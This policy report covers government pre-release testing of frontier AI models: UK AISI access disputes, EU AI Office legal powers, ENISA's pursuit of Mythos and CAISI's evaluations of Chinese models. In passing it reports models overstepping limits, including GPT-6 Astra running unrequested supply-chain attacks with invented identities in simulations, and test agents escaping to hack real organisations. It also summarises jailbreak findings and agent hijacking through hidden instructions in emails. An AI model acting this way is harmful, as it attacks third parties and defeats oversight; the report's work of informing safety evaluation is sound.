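| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; anyone can test the models whose weights it publishes | Unclear |

The blanks for Microsoft, xAI and Meta do not show that those companies refused, because UK AISI has reported by name on only some of the models it has assessed, and a company can let it test a model without either side announcing it. Microsoft and xAI have signed testing agreements with CAISI, so they accept government testing in principle. But UK AISI's strong reputation for access comes mostly from its access to two companies' models.

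Google's record is more mixed than its early promise suggests. *Time* magazine reported in August 2025 that Google had given UK AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it. When Google launched Gemini 3 that November, it said the institute had received early access. Google DeepMind also signed a new research memorandum with the institute, which AISI describes as deepening their partnership. The agreement is useful, but it doesn't commit Google to provide each new model in time for testing.

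### What the tests of 2025 and 2026 found

Much of the institute's published work in 2025 concerned safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that testers had found universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of dangerous requests, in every system they tried. Finding them was getting harder, however, and the time an expert needed to find one rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led to engineering fixes.

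By 2026 the institute was also publishing alarming results about what models could do and what they would do unprompted. In its September simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of cases, according to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026). The model invented identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects, although the testers had told it only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation.

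OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on UK AISI's tests of the model's alignment and monitorability, meaning how easily an overseer can tell what the model is doing. The monitorability tests suggest that the institute could read the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI hides from ordinary customers.

The cyber results changed fastest. The network that Mythos Preview took over in April 2026 was small and weakly defended. The institute has since built harder ones with advice from the NCSC, and on 1 December it reported on the hardest, called Zero Energy. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network whose security design experts had reviewed. Unlike earlier tests, it has no deliberately planted way in, so an attacker has to find a weakness that the designers did not know about.

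UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the Zero Energy network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a 78% success rate would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is probably higher than 78%.

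OpenAI had let the institute switch off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions would do worse. The NCSC still responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) covered only OpenAI's models, so Britain has no public Zero Energy score for Claude or Gemini. The institute expects to test other companies' models.

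### Early September: one model withheld, another tested

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. It had not given Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) relays the *Financial Times*' report that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute before releasing a model. When asked, the Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to work closely with industry partners, "including Anthropic".

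Jones writes that Mythos 5.1 went only to "US vetting organisations", which suggests that American testers had replaced British ones. Anthropic's announcement said that the model was available to "a set of U.S. organizations" through its trusted access programmes for cyber defence and life sciences, which gave them access to use the model rather than evaluate it. But American evaluators, including METR, also had access, and Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, notes the *Financial Times*' finding that similar US organisations had access.

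British testers could still query Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but its filters made it a poor replacement.

OpenAI acted differently in the same week. It let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before releasing the model on 3 September. OpenAI rates Astra's hacking ability as "critical", so an American company could evidently still give a foreign institute a very dangerous model at the start of September.

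Anthropic had more to fear from Washington, because the Commerce Department could bring back the June export controls. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was coordinating with the US government over access for international partners. The incident in UK AISI's July tests may also have given Anthropic its own reason for caution. Nobody has said publicly which of these mattered more. The risk of renewed export controls seems the better explanation, since it fits Anthropic's wording and explains why American customers came first.

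### The request from the National Cyber Director

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that it had not had access to Anthropic's model, Stan reports.

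A senior administration official gave Politico a blunter reason than the need to secure American systems first, saying that these were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That claim is hard to reconcile with the testing of Astra. If the policy covered every model, either American testers had finished with Astra early enough for the British to test it before 3 September, or OpenAI had not followed the policy. It is quite possible that the Americans had finished early, because the June executive order already encouraged companies to give Washington an early look. In that case the request mainly delayed the institute's access, and the delay would be long only if a company released its model as soon as the Americans were done.

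It is also unclear when officials first made the request. Politico's report came more than three weeks after Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. Some later accounts, including Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attribute the withholding to a White House order in September. This could be right only if officials made their wishes known by September 1. Butcher describes an order and a ban, while Politico, Bloomberg and Reuters all describe a request. No public evidence suggests that the companies faced a legal prohibition on testing in September.

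### How many models were withheld

Most reports name one withheld model, Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026) gives a higher count in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reporting that the September request was the second in a month for which Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The article names three models released on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

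The evidence for those three is weak. Kelly relied on Politico's account of a request about new models in general, and neither company had answered questions by publication. The three models were already public by then, so the question is whether the institute had them before 22 September, and Kelly cites no one on this. The headline says only that the companies "could" withhold models. There is good evidence that one model was withheld, and up to three more may have been. No report gives direct evidence that OpenAI kept anything back.

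One model was still a substantial loss. UK AISI found that recent Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. This gap is a rough estimate of how much warning Britain has between the release of a dangerous closed model and the appearance of a similar open-weight one. The first report of the White House's reversal came 40 days after the release of Mythos 5.1. If the current gap holds, that is between a fifth and a third of the warning time.

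### The October reversal

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind. According to The Straits Times, developers could again give UK AISI early access without coming into conflict with the White House. Butcher's summary of the *Telegraph* story says the decision covered Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that testing would continue and said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models.

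Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The institute had begun waiting for Anthropic's best model more than three weeks earlier, and none of the reports says that it received Mythos 5.1 after the reversal.

British accounts attribute the reversal to diplomacy. The *Telegraph* credited Narayan's behind-the-scenes lobbying, and Narayan told reporters that Britain had worked closely with the United States. Stan reports that he also credited a recent AI summit at which King Charles hosted ministers and technology executives. British ministers have an obvious interest in this explanation. The *Straits Times* saw the reversal as part of a softer American line on AI safety, noting that two days earlier Trump's AI task force had said developers must report security incidents with their models. The White House did not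 publicly explain the reversal, so it is impossible to say how much each factor contributed.

UK AISI's staff, budget and security had persuaded the companies, but the US government had a separate decision to make, and Britain needed a political channel to influence it. It is unclear exactly what restored access. Parliament passed no law giving the institute a right to models, Congress passed none protecting companies that share them, and the institute's own strengths cannot have changed much in 17 days. A country with an equally good laboratory and a worse relationship with Washington might still not have access.

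### Tests since October

Both companies appear to have resumed pre-release testing. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Two days later, Mowshowitz reviewed the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and listed a section on testing by UK AISI. The institute almost certainly had the model before release, because two days would hardly have been enough to test it and write up the results.

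The section is part of the card's chapter on alignment, which covers whether the model misbehaves. It does not show whether Anthropic has also resumed letting the institute run cyber tests with the filters off. The July incident happened in that kind of testing, which was also what concerned the White House. UK AISI said it expects to test other companies' models on Zero Energy in future, which is weak evidence that it had not yet tested Claude on it.

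OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a UK AISI finding of misalignment among the card's contents. The Zero Energy results followed two weeks later. OpenAI has therefore given the institute access to its two strongest releases of the autumn and let it publish unflattering results about both.

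### How secure the access is now

British access still depends on the companies' goodwill and Washington's tolerance. The memorandums that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have signed with Britain are not legally binding, so the institute could not have sued over Mythos 5.1. It also could not have proved who was responsible. For more than three weeks, the public record showed only that the model's developer had skipped a test, until a leak to Politico revealed that the White House was involved.

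Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute could compel companies to share models only if Parliament passed legislation. Such a law would help with a company that was merely reluctant. It would help much less if the White House objected, because the company would have to choose between the two governments, and the American one can do it more harm. Britain could forbid the sale of untested models, but British hospitals and banks would then lose tools that their attackers might still have. Compulsion could also make companies share less of what they now volunteer, such as the known weaknesses of their filters, because their lawyers would want to check every document first.

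Britain can also make the institute more useful to Washington. UK AISI has shared results with its American counterpart since 2024, so when officials delay a British test, they also delay findings that might protect American networks. Irving, who has now left the institute, told the *Guardian* that the companies themselves lack the security to stop "an adversarial country from stealing the models". If he is right, the fear of theft is a weaker reason for delay. A copy in London adds some risk, but a hostile intelligence service may be able to steal the model from the company anyway.

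Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on early access. They suggest that it help British testing firms become trusted suppliers, and that it take up neglected research, such as ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. Britain could do this whatever the White House decided, and Inspect shows that other countries will adopt the institute's tools. But this work would not have enabled the institute to warn the NCSC in advance that a model could break into a well-designed network, because that requires access to the model itself.

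Britain's own policy may strain the arrangement too. According to Butcher, in the speech that confirmed the restored access, Narayan was also due to argue that AI companies cannot be left to regulate themselves, and to announce stricter rules for critical infrastructure companies on reporting AI-related security breaches. Those rules would not give UK AISI any power over developers. But the institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and if the government used the institute's findings to justify binding rules for developers, developers would have more reason to treat it like a regulator and show it less.

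## The European Union's legal power to demand access

When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, the institute had no legal remedy. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has been able to demand documents from a developer and access to a model since 2 August 2026, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. Public reports from the first months describe only demands for documents. ENISA, the EU agency that did receive frontier models, cannot fine anyone and received the models because the companies agreed.

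### From documents to weights

The AI Act covers companies anywhere in the world that put a general-purpose model on the EU market. Its heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act, as passed in 2024, presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which includes practically every frontier model. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

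In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission says its first choice is to hold "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and that the AI Office may use its formal powers where these dialogues are not sufficient.

The Commission's first formal power is to request information. Under Article 91 of the Act, it may ask a developer for the documents that the Act already requires developers to write, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance (Springlex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*). The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, can also ask the Commission to send a request. A developer that gives incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

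To test the model itself, the AI Office needs Article 92. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it does not need the board's approval. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two possible grounds:

- The AI Office wants to check whether a developer is complying, and the information it got under Article 91 is insufficient.
- It wants to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, in particular after the scientific panel has issued a formal alert.

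On the first ground, the AI Office has less reason to ask for a model if the developer has answered its questions fully. The second ground can apply even when the answers are complete, so full answers don't rule out an inspection.

The request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing. The Act lets the Commission ask for access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It does not mention weights, so a developer might have argued that the Commission could not ask for them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, makes that argument much harder because it lists weights, as well as internal access, the servers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state during a conversation. Access may extend to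 everything the developer's own employees can access.

On paper, this goes beyond the deepest access that Charnock and colleagues propose, which leaves the weights with the developer. But the regulation also requires access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. If the AI Office could answer its question through an API, a developer would have a good case in court against handing over the weights. The developer would have a much weaker case for leaving its safety filters on, because it must not impose constraints that "materially impede" an appropriate evaluation.

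The Commission may also require a developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. This is sensible because a developer that could read the AI Office's prompts could train its next model to pass the same test. But logs also help a developer notice when someone is using a stolen key, as thieves did with METR's for three weeks. If someone stole the AI Office's key while logging was off, the AI Office would have to notice the theft largely by itself.

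### Experts, secrets and fines

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call or from a standing list, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or use the EU's ordinary procurement rules. To judge their independence, it has to consider shared ownership and staff, and any contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. Apollo Research and METR signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026, so the Commission would have to weigh those agreements before appointing either, even to test another company's model. The rule does not bar them outright, and if it did, the AI Office would lose some of the most experienced evaluators.

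A developer can object to an expert but has no veto. The Commission may dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential material, or one the developer has "manifestly and unequivocally" shown to be unqualified or not independent.

Article 78 of the Act requires officials and experts to protect trade secrets, including source code. They must ask only for data that is strictly necessary, secure it, and delete it when they no longer need it. The EU's founding treaty adds a duty of secrecy that continues after officials leave their jobs. But Article 78 allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to keep it confidential.

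A developer's secrets could also reach its competitors' lawyers. If the Commission opens a fining case against one company and the file contains another company's documents, the accused company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions, though they may not show it to their client. The Commission can withhold a document only in exceptional circumstances. Under the Commission's regulation, a company that voluntarily supplies documents for such a case thereby agrees to this access. A cautious legal department might therefore advise against volunteering anything sensitive.

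The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer for refusing access, and does not have to prove that the model is dangerous. Before imposing a fine, it must send preliminary findings and give the company at least 21 days to reply.

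A large developer could probably afford the fine. It has more to fear from the Commission's power to restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal from the European market.

### What the AI Office can reach before release

The AI Act makes it doubtful that the Commission can evaluate models before release, although *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) says it can. Article 3(63)'s definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before that point. A developer in San Francisco with a finished but unreleased model could argue that the AI Office has nothing to evaluate yet.

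The Commission has some grounds for arguing that its powers apply before a model is released. A developer must notify the Commission when it learns that a model in development will count as one of the most advanced. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, which would make little sense if the Act covered nothing before release. And the implementing regulation allows urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the Commission sees a likely infringement. But a power to block a release is not a right to test the model beforehand. A court would probably have to settle how far Article 92 reaches, and the Act's pre-release exclusion carries more weight than the Commission's guidelines.

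The Act also gives the AI Office little power over a model that a company never offers in the EU. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations, it could plausibly say that the model was not on the EU market. But Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released to the public. If Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 in the EU, the AI Office could demand access to it with its safeguards off and so test something very close to Mythos 5.1, although the testing would still happen after release.

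American law might block the most intrusive demands. The US government would have good legal grounds to stop Anthropic from sending model weights to the EU, but much weaker grounds to stop European officials from querying a model on Anthropic's own servers. The AI Office is therefore more likely to get query access than weights, whatever the regulation allows.

### The Code of Practice and its signatories

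The Act may not let the AI Office evaluate models before release, but the EU's Code of Practice partly fills this gap. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk before it goes on the market. The chapter suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most tests. After release, signatories are supposed to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its visible reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

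The promise of outside testing before release has two main exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluators if its new model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none. In the second case, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

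The developer also chooses the evaluators. A company can meet this part of the Code by hiring a private organisation, without letting the AI Office or any national institute query the model. The AI Office receives a report on the model's risks, which should include the outside evaluators' findings. That report is much more useful than a press release, but it covers tests that the AI Office did not design.

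Most major Western developers signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Two others did not:

- xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and objected to other parts of the Code as harmful to innovation. That chapter contains the promises about outside evaluators, so on this subject xAI agreed to as much as Anthropic did.
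- Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

No Chinese company was on the first list of signatories, which the Commission published on 1 August 2025.

The Act applies equally to companies that refuse to sign the Code. They have to show that they comply in some other way, and the Commission has warned that they may get more requests for information and access because it knows less about how they work. Meta and several Chinese developers have published weights for some of their models, which the AI Office can download without asking. For these developers, refusing to sign mainly keeps outsiders from accessing closed or unreleased models.

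Signing the Code also leaves a developer a lot of discretion. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that the Code specifies where companies should disclose something but mostly lets them decide what is relevant and how to describe it. For example, when GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. OpenAI disclosed this cautious choice but did not indicate that another company might have chosen differently.

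Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points where developers make such judgements, and to have each company explain its decision at each point. This would make companies easier to compare, but the AI Office would still need access to the model or the raw results to check whether a company had described its tests accurately.

### The pursuit of Mythos

The EU spent about five months from April 2026 trying to get access to Mythos, and for most of that time it had no power to compel anyone to provide it. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in software their banks and governments used every day. No European institution could see the findings.

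In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups also wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, asking for ENISA to get access, according to The Next Web. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing on 6 May, citing short notice. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, said at the hearing that talks with the company had not produced access, LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. She said the AI Office's own analysis showed significant capabilities, but without the model, that analysis must have depended on what Anthropic and other testers had disclosed.

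Politico reported on 11 May that George Osborne, a former British chancellor who now worked for OpenAI, had written to the Commission offering use access to a new model that could find and exploit software flaws. Osborne said the aim was to ensure that Europe's institutions, utilities and infrastructure "are properly defended". OpenAI had not yet granted any access, although the headline on LaCasse's article suggested it had.

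In response to Anthropic's reluctance, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos once the AI Office's powers began in August. He was now referring to access for evaluation, since the AI Office is responsible for enforcement. Other officials wanted European organisations to be able to work with the model. Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May to learn more about the model's capabilities and ask Anthropic to make it available to the bloc.

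Anthropic held that it needed US government clearance before giving any foreign government access, according to Quartz, which drew on CNBC and Bloomberg. Bloomberg had also reported that the US government blocked at least some of the company's earlier attempts to widen its programme. So US officials were apparently deciding who could have access to Mythos weeks before the June export directive, and Anthropic's refusals that spring are weaker evidence of its own wishes than they seemed at the time.

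The trip seems to have helped. That weekend Anthropic told the Commission it would let ENISA into Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders, but the terms still had to be settled. A source quoted in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* wanted "an appropriate framework guaranteeing secure access", and ENISA said that nothing had been confirmed.

On 12 June, the US export directive halted progress on EU access. Virkkunen replied that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026)). On 1 July, the day after the controls ended, the Commission acknowledged that the invitation had not "concretely materialized in effective access" (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026)).

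Anthropic did attend a second hearing, on 14 July, but sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff, instead of Sarah Heck, the head of public policy, whom the committee had requested. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that the Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak concluded that Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe". Greenberg might have been the better witness on the model's capabilities, but he was not an obvious choice to negotiate access. He promised continued cooperation with the US government and praised the company's talks with European officials, but gave no date for ENISA's access.

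ENISA finally received Mythos 5 in September, and Regnier confirmed on the 10th that it was testing the model. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA had already received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and then GPT-6 Astra. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* adds that ENISA may use Mythos only for defence and did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1.

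| Date in 2026 | What happened | Kind of access | Did an EU body have the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI offered the Commission a cyber model | Use | No |
| About 1 June | Anthropic invited ENISA into Glasswing | Use | No |
| By early September | OpenAI gave ENISA GPT-5.6-Cyber, then GPT-6 Astra | Probably use | Yes |
| By 10 September | Anthropic gave ENISA Mythos 5 | Use, for defence only, though the Commission called it testing | Yes |
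| From August | The AI Office sent requests for information | Neither: documents and answers only | No |

Nobody has said publicly whether the August deadline changed Anthropic's mind. The company had agreed in principle two months before the AI Office's powers began, so fear of a fine does not explain the invitation well, though it might have sped up the final negotiations. The end of the export controls probably mattered more, but it was not enough on its own, since ENISA waited another two months for access.

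### What the AI Office has requested since August

Reports about the AI Office's first requests leave it unclear how many companies it questioned about safety. The Commission said on 1 September that it had sent requests to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). MLex reported that the questions covered safety, security and training, and that the companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), relaying Euractiv, reports that more than 30 companies got questions about copyright, while a smaller, unnamed group got separate questions about the security of the most advanced models. Virkkunen said this group did not include every developer because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some.

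The second set deals directly with outside testing. The AI Office asked what access companies give external evaluators and what they do about the evaluators' recommendations. It also asked how they protect their models from theft, by people or by other AI systems, and how they monitor use after release. The answers could be useful because the AI Office can compare the access that all developers gave to all their evaluators, while UK AISI knows only what it received itself, and because a false answer could lead to a fine.

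Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that by October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). It asked, among other things, whether the companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

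"Investigating" may overstate how far the AI Office had got. The Star describes requests for information as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office will have met the first ground for demanding access to the models under Article 92.

Lawyers who spoke about the case doubt that the Act applies, because the agents escaped during tests and the Act exempts research. This objection is strong if the model was unreleased at the time, but much weaker if it was already on sale in Europe, since the exemption covers only what happens before a model goes on the market. Article 2(8) also excludes testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption. The companies could say that this was not real-world testing because they never meant their agents to leave the simulation. The Commission could reply that the agents broke into the systems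 of real organisations.

Some Chinese companies have also received requests, but InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026), a Ukrainian report of an interview with Virkkunen, does not name them. A request for documents is an easy way to test how far EU law reaches into China. If a company ignored one, the Commission could fine it or restrict its sales in Europe, but neither measure would do much about weights that people had already downloaded.

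The AI Office may not yet be ready to test a frontier model properly. About 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Virkkunen said in the same October interview that evaluation needs highly qualified specialists and enough time, and that some models have become so powerful that they are increasingly hard to assess. The Commission is building a secure testing platform with ENISA and its own research centre, and the platform should be ready by the end of 2026, according to Techzine.

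Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier developers. The implementing regulation already allows access as deep as an employee's, but only for a particular evaluation with a stated purpose and deadline. A permanent team would probably need the companies' consent or a new law.

### Whether regulators get less than institutes

RUSI plausibly explains that companies hold back because the AI Office can act on any breach it finds. If UK AISI finds a flaw in a safety filter, it reports the flaw to the company, whereas the AI Office could use the same flaw as evidence for a fine.

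heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported in June that UK AISI had been allowed to test Anthropic's Mythos model, while ENISA was still waiting for terms and a date. The EU's power to fine Anthropic may have contributed to the delay, but only indirectly. ENISA is not the regulator and cannot fine Anthropic itself, but it supports the Commission department to which the AI Office belongs, so Anthropic might have worried that ENISA would pass its findings to the Office. Other obstacles were more immediate: Anthropic was waiting for Washington, the EU had no secure testing platform, and ENISA had no record of testing frontier models like the one UK AISI had built up since 2023.

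OpenAI's behaviour also counts against a simple version of the claim. OpenAI faces the same fines as Anthropic, but it offered the Commission a model before anyone could compel it to, and ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from both ENISA and UK AISI, so the difference between a regulator and an institute cannot explain that decision.

Regulators receive some information that institutes have no right to. The AI Office gets notifications of new models and, from signatories, reports on their risks. UK AISI has received details of filters and their weaknesses, but only because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to share them. A regulator may well get more documents than an institute but less access to the models themselves. So far, the US government and the AI Office's inexperience probably explain more of this gap in access than fear of fines does.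 That fear may grow, because the AI Office could not fine anyone under these rules until August 2026.

The AI Office's power to compel access is also limited in practice. It can order a company to provide a working connection to its model, with the filters off and no hidden restrictions, but it will find it much harder to make the company's engineers helpful. A resentful developer can comply fully with a request without telling the evaluators that they have set up the surrounding software badly.

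### Mistral

Mistral is French, so the US government has less say over what the company shows European officials than it has over American developers. If pressure from home governments were the only obstacle to access, Mistral should be the easiest developer for the AI Office to deal with.

Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU's Code in full, but by December 2025 it had not published the safety policy it promised at Seoul. In July 2025, shortly before Mistral signed the Code, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined other European business leaders in asking the EU to pause key parts of the AI Act for two years. The request suggests that a European developer will not necessarily welcome EU regulation, though it does not show that the company will resist testing.

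It is unclear whether Mistral has given an unreleased model to the AI Office, a foreign institute or INESIA, the AI evaluation institute France has had since early 2025. The French armed forces ministry announced an agreement in January 2026 to use Mistral's models, but this isn't evidence that Mistral is willing to have them tested. Euractiv asked Mistral whether it had received one of the AI Office's first requests, and the company had not responded by publication, according to Nemko Digital. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not responded either, so little can be inferred from Mistral's silence.

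Mistral nonetheless publishes the weights of many of its models, including Mistral Large 3 in December 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic withhold the weights of their best models. Evaluators in any country can examine Mistral's published models without its permission, but not the models it keeps closed.

The legal power also gives evaluators no time with a model before release, when access matters most for open-weight models. If the AI Office found a dangerous capability in a closed model a week after launch, it could order the developer to withdraw the model, and customers would lose access. If it found the same capability in weights that Mistral had published, Mistral could take down the download page but could not recall copies already downloaded.

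## American and Chinese developers and each other's evaluators

Western governments test Chinese models mainly by downloading the weights, as anyone can with Mistral's. No Chinese company is publicly known to have given an unreleased model to a foreign government's testers or to an international body. Zhipu and MiniMax signed the Seoul commitments, but neither is known to have invited a foreign institute to test a model.

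But foreign governments may never have asked. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that US officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with Chinese safety researchers. A tester who can download a model for free on release day also has little reason to spend months negotiating for access a few weeks earlier. The lack of a case is therefore weak evidence that Chinese companies would refuse.

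No American company is known to have given a Chinese evaluator an unreleased model, and Anthropic has turned down at least one Chinese request for access.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and Moonshot

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them on its own servers, so it did not need DeepSeek's permission and DeepSeek could not see the prompts.

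The largest differences were in security. CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than the American models to follow the hidden instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware in the simulation. When CAISI used a common jailbreak to make openly malicious requests, R1-0528 complied with 94% of them and the American models with 8%.

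These figures are a fair guide for a company that downloads R1-0528 and runs it without adding protections. They may overstate the danger of DeepSeek's own app, which has filters that do not come with the weights. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 were available only as services, so their scores may include protections that the downloaded DeepSeek models lacked.

CAISI also evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025. It judged the model to be the most capable from a Chinese developer at the time, but less capable than the leading American models.

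That gap has since narrowed, at least in hacking. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation of Chinese models in 2026. They report that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, identified a Zhipu model as the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far. An American developer had found in September that the model could build complete exploits by itself, at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview. According to the committees, anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

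The committees also cite public reports that an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. Testers who download a model's weights can warn banks that such an attack is possible, but attackers get the weights on the same day.

### Chinese objections to American testing

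Chinese critics mostly question the motives behind American warnings. In *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, Ma (2026) complains that some people still "hype so-called safety risks" of open models, especially Chinese ones. Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told the newspaper that these claims apply zero-sum logic to risks that all of humanity faces. The article does not name CAISI, but the complaint fits how American officials have used CAISI's work. When CAISI released the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited them as proof that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

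CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek included an openly political test, which counted how many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives each model repeated. It found four times as many in DeepSeek's answers as in those of the American models. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so DeepSeek did worse on this test partly because it followed those rules. Asia Society also describes some American assessments of Chinese models as politicised.

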